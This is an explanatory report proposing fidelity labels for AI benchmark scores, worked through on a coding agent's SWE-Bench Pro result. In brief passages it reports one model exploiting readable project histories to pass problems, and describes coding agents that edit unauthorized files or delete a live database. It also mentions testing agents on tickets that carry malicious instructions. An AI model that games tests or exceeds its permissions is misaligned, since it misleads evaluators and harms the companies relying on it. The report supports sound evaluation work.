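A fidelity label can take most of its fields from existing forms. Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft present one of the most detailed in *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026). The title refers to the appearance of safety that arises when people treat a test result as proof of more than the test measured. Their form has 13 categories and links one claim about one version of a product to one decision. A label has to be shorter because it must accompany a score.

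### The fields

| Field | What the evaluator enters | Where the field comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | One of the four classes, and whether the test items are public | The classes have no single source; the Canadian government's post asks about public and private data |
| Exposure | An entry for each of the five types of contamination | Angulo and colleagues |
| System | Model, harness and tools, with versions and a date | Hsu and colleagues |
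| Budget and safeguards | Attempts, turns, reasoning effort, filters and fallback models | STREAM for the budget, Palia and colleagues for the safeguards |
| Grader | How it decides, and its known errors in both directions | Palia and colleagues; Ganhotra |
| Differences from the target setting | Tools, data, users, permissions and stakes | The fidelity statement of Hsu and colleagues |
| Paired evidence | Results for the same systems in the target setting | The "evidence transfer" category of Palia and colleagues |
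| Claims | The narrowest claim that the result supports, and wider ones that it doesn't | Singh and colleagues; Palia and colleagues |

The system field covers more than the model because the same product can carry very different risks depending on how it is set up. Hsu and colleagues compare an agent that has read-only credentials in a sandbox to the same agent with production credentials.

Evaluators must be able to enter "unknown" in any field, or they will guess or leave the field out. Angulo and colleagues want a reason with each "unknown". Palia and colleagues allow "not assessed" and "withheld", so readers can distinguish an answer someone could still find from one someone already has.

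### The completed label

The 80.3% pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public split is for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of partners in June 2026. Its system card gives 80% for Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model with extra safeguards. In this example, the target setting is a company that wants an agent to fix bugs and add features in its private code.

| Field | Entry for the 80.3% result |
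| --- | --- |
| Environment | Proxy benchmark with public items: 731 problems from open-source projects |
| Exposure: direct | Not controlled, because the problems are public; Anthropic screens for memorization |
| Exposure: derivative | Not controlled; copyleft licences may deter developers from training on the code |
| Exposure: temporal | Not applicable |
| Exposure: distributional | Unknown |
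| Exposure: acquired | Unknown; the score comes with no statement about network access or project history |
| System | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026; harness and version unknown |
| Budget and safeguards | Maximum reasoning effort, average of five trials; turn limit unknown; no fallback to a weaker model, unlike Fable 5 |
| Grader | Hidden tests; OpenAI's reviewers judged 27% to 34% of the problems broken, some too strict and some too lenient |
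| Difference: tools | The build tools already work; a company's may need internal services |
| Difference: data | Open-source code instead of the company's own |
| Difference: users | Experts clarified each task in writing; the company's tickets may be vague |
| Difference: permissions | The agent only has to submit a patch; at the company it might merge code or hold passwords |
| Difference: stakes | A bad patch costs nothing |
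| Paired evidence | None for this model |
| Claim supported | At maximum effort, Mythos 5 passes the tests for about 80% of these problems |
| Claims not supported | Maintainers would accept its patches at a similar rate; it can work unattended |

The unknown harness could have changed the score a great deal. Morph, the vendor that relays the leaderboards of Deng and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% in its developer's own harness and 41.0% in the benchmark's standard one. Morph also describes a test that a user ran with another harness, mini-swe-agent, which left each project's full history readable. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 problems. It might have solved some of those anyway, so the inflation was probably smaller than 21 points. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that hides the history and blocks network access. If Anthropic's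 harness did the same, Anthropic could remove much of the doubt about acquired contamination by saying so in one sentence.

Safeguards made almost no difference here, but they can matter more on other tests. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts there triggered a safety refusal, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then took over.

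The date also matters because the 80.3% no longer shows the best that models can do on this benchmark. By late September, Morph was listing a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the result gives each claim

The result directly supports the claim that the agent passes these coding tests. With 731 problems, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, if the problems are treated as a sample of similar ones. The grader's faults create much more uncertainty about the agent's skill. Mythos 5 passed about 587 problems (80.3%). If the engineers in OpenAI's audit were right that 249 problems are broken, 482 are sound. Mythos 5 must have passed at least 338 of those (587 − 249) and may have passed all of them, so its score on the sound problems could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

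A second score on the sound problems alone would close this gap, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem. Morph reports that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, released a checked version with 642 problems in September. The checked version has only 89 fewer problems than before, although OpenAI's reviewers found at least 200 broken, so Scale AI may have repaired some or judged them less harshly. Running Mythos 5 on this version, in a harness that hides the fixes, would still be a clear improvement.

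The result is encouraging but indirect evidence that maintainers would accept the agent's code. Code usually has to pass the tests to be accepted, but METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed. We can't infer a rejection rate for Mythos 5 from their verdicts, because it is newer and may write cleaner code. But reviewers also have more to object to in SWE-Bench Pro, where solutions average 107 lines across four files, compared with 12 lines in one file for typical earlier benchmarks, according to Deng and colleagues.

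A larger version of METR's study, comparing a random sample of Mythos 5's patches with the original human fixes, would close the gap. With 200 of each, the difference in acceptance rates would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A company running the study for itself should use its own engineers as reviewers and its own tickets as tasks.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is a step in that direction. It uses ten tasks from private codebases licensed from companies, and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolved 38.8% of attempts. That is less than half of 80%, but it comes from a later model and only ten tasks. If the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, the margin of error could be 30 points or more, however often Specific Labs repeats each task.

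The result gives almost no support to the claim that the agent can be deployed unattended. Palia and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that completes the requested change but also modifies files it wasn't authorized to touch. A benchmark's tests would detect this only if the extra edits broke something they check. The company would need to test the agent with its real tools and permissions, including on tickets that contain malicious instructions. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, failing a minimum safety requirement blocks the profile, however many tasks the agent completes.

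### Minimum evidence for other claims

The three coding claims are examples of more general kinds of claims. The next table gives the least evidence that would justify extending a result from each class of environment to a target setting. These minimums are judgments based on how such claims have held up or failed in practice, since no standard sets them.

| Claim | Toy fixture | Proxy benchmark | Private held-out set | Production route |
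| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The behaviour can occur | A checked log | A checked log; for an ability, a check that the model didn't recall the answer | A checked log; for an ability, a check that no answer was available during the test | A checked log |
| One model is better than another | Matching ranks in the target setting for several similar models | The same, plus equal harnesses and budgets, and exposure checks | As for a proxy benchmark, without the check for direct contamination | Random assignment of tasks to models |
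| The success rate is at a certain level | A new test on a random sample of target tasks | Known grader error, exposure checks, and paired results on a random sample of target tasks | As for a proxy benchmark, without the check for direct contamination | Checked outcomes for a random sample of all attempts, including rejected ones |
| The behaviour has a certain rate in use | How often the situation arises in real use, and the rate when it does | Rates by task type, the real mix of tasks, and a check on some real tasks | As for a proxy benchmark | A random sample of current traffic and a validated grader; for an unreleased model, replay with a record of accurate forecasts |
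| The system is safe to deploy | Tests of the whole system with its real permissions, plus the evidence for the production route | The same as for a toy fixture | The same as for a toy fixture | Gradual release, tested limits on the agent, monitoring, and adversarial tests for rare, severe failures |

The column for private held-out sets is for realistic items, so a private toy fixture needs the evidence listed in the toy column. The minimums apply only to positive claims about safety, because one verified severe failure in any environment can be enough to reject such a claim.

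The row on comparing models matters more than it may seem. Anthropic lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than 20 points behind Mythos 5, but it takes competitors' figures from their own reports or from leaderboards. The Decoder reported that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index, that agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A buyer using the index to choose between the two would have picked Claude Code before the change and Codex a month later.

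### Claims that a model lacks an ability

One success shows that a model can do a task, if nobody gave it the answer, but even a thousand failures may show only that the evaluators did not bring out its full ability. Such a false negative is especially dangerous when the ability is harmful, because developers may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

GPT-5's scores show how large the error can be. In early runs with limits on cost and turns, it solved 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public problems. Scale AI acknowledged that the limits were holding models back and began new runs with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. Deng and colleagues' leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, at high reasoning effort. The effort setting may also have changed, so the limits may not explain the whole difference, but 23.3% was well below the most GPT-5 could do.

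Safeguards can hide an ability too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do if someone got around the safeguards. Software faults can have a similar effect. Morph describes a report that one way of running SWE-Bench Pro stopped any test suite that took longer than 60 seconds and silently counted the attempt as a failure.

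Even Mythos 5's failures are weak evidence of a limit. It failed about 144 problems, but the engineers in OpenAI's audit thought roughly 180 had faults that made them unfairly hard. All 144 could be among those.

Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore try more than one good harness, raise the budget until the score stops improving, remove safeguards that interfere, and read the failed attempts to look for faults in the test. Even then, the safest wording is that the model did not succeed with that much effort. Palia and colleagues likewise argue that the failure rate testers observe under attack depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge and budget, and that no finite test covers everything an attacker might try.

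### Whether the evidence is enough for a decision

A well-supported claim may still not justify the decision someone wants to base on it. Palia and colleagues trace a chain from a product's risks to the test, the evidence, the claim and the decision, and argue that every step needs its own justification. They recommend starting with the decision, by stating the proposed action and exactly which claim would justify it.

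The same result can justify one action but not another. If a coding agent deletes a live database once, that is enough reason to take away its permission, even if nobody knows how often it would happen again. Choosing between two agents requires results under matched conditions, and deploying either one requires evidence about the product itself and the controls around it.

Suppose a good patch saves a company two hours of work, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to review each patch and reliably catches the bad ones. The agent saves time overall if more than one patch in eight is good (15 minutes divided by 120). A score of 80% is so far above that threshold that the company could reasonably start a trial, even though it doesn't know how many patches its engineers would accept.

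Now suppose nobody reviews the patches, and a serious failure takes 500 hours to repair. Even if every other patch is good, the agent saves time only if such failures occur in fewer than one patch in 250. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 750 realistic tasks with no serious failures. SWE-Bench Pro's public split has nearly that many problems, but its agents have no live database to delete, so passing all of them would not show that serious failures are rare enough.

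Palia and colleagues end each record with a short synthesis that names the evidence, the claim, what remains uncertain and the recommended action. For a company with access to Mythos 5, it might read:

> Claude Mythos 5's 80.3% pass rate at maximum effort partially supports the claim that it can draft useful patches for our code, provided our tasks resemble the benchmark's. The result does not show how many patches our engineers would accept, or what the agent would do with wider permissions. We should run a trial in which an engineer reviews every patch, and reassess if the model, harness or permissions change.

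If the company accepts the remaining uncertainty, the record should name the person who accepted it. "Insufficient evidence" is also a valid outcome. Palia and colleagues deliberately set no passing score. That is sensible because the stakes vary so much, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the company. They base their proposal on professional experience and twelve illustrative products, and they say it should remain a proposal until studies show that it changes what people claim or decide.

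### Objections to labelling

A class name alone leaves out too much to be quoted without the other fields. "Proxy benchmark" covers both SWE-Bench Pro's public problems and its private commercial ones, though models score very differently on the two, and it doesn't specify permissions or stakes. The class is still useful as an index. Someone comparing fifty results can use it to find the toy fixtures quickly, then read the differences field for the few results that matter.

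Developers might also choose whichever class makes their result look best. Specific Labs tested its agents on tasks it describes as coming from "private production codebases". The right entry is a private proxy benchmark because the agents served no real users, though a careless reader could take the phrase to mean a production result. It helps to assign a result to the production route only if the system was serving real users at the time. The poor agreement between Angulo's coders suggests that rules can't settle every case, so the label should also state who filled it in. Hsu and colleagues already separate what a firm asserts from what it has tested and what an outsider has verified.

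A developer can avoid the choice by publishing a score with almost no description. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI's announcement discloses nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Most of the benchmark's label would read "withheld", which would at least show a buyer how little published evidence supports the score.

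The most serious objection is that people will ignore careful labels. Ganhotra has good evidence for this. OpenAI noted beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen "evidence of memorization", Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies kept reporting the scores. Details also get lost in retelling. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* attributes Mythos 5's 80.3% to Fable 5, the only one of the two that most people can use. The error is only 0.3 points here, but the same mix-up on Terminal-Bench would be almost four points.

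Labels can still be useful to the few people who read them. According to Morph, Scale AI has not published which version of mini-swe-agent produced each score on its leaderboard, so outsiders can't tell which scores the readable project histories may have inflated. A label with the version number would have helped them work this out months later, even if every buyer had ignored it.

Labels would have more effect on decisions if they were required. A buyer could refuse to consider a score without one, or a firm could require a valid profile before giving an agent more authority. This creates a risk that Palia and colleagues call "compliance theater", in which people fill in the form to get approval and nobody examines the reasoning. They suggest linking important entries to evidence that a reviewer can inspect and recording reviewers' disagreements.

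Researchers could test whether the labels work by showing the same scores to several hundred software buyers and adding labels for a randomly chosen half of them. They would ask each buyer which agent they would choose and how much authority they would give it. If the two groups answered alike, labels in that form would be of little use to buyers.
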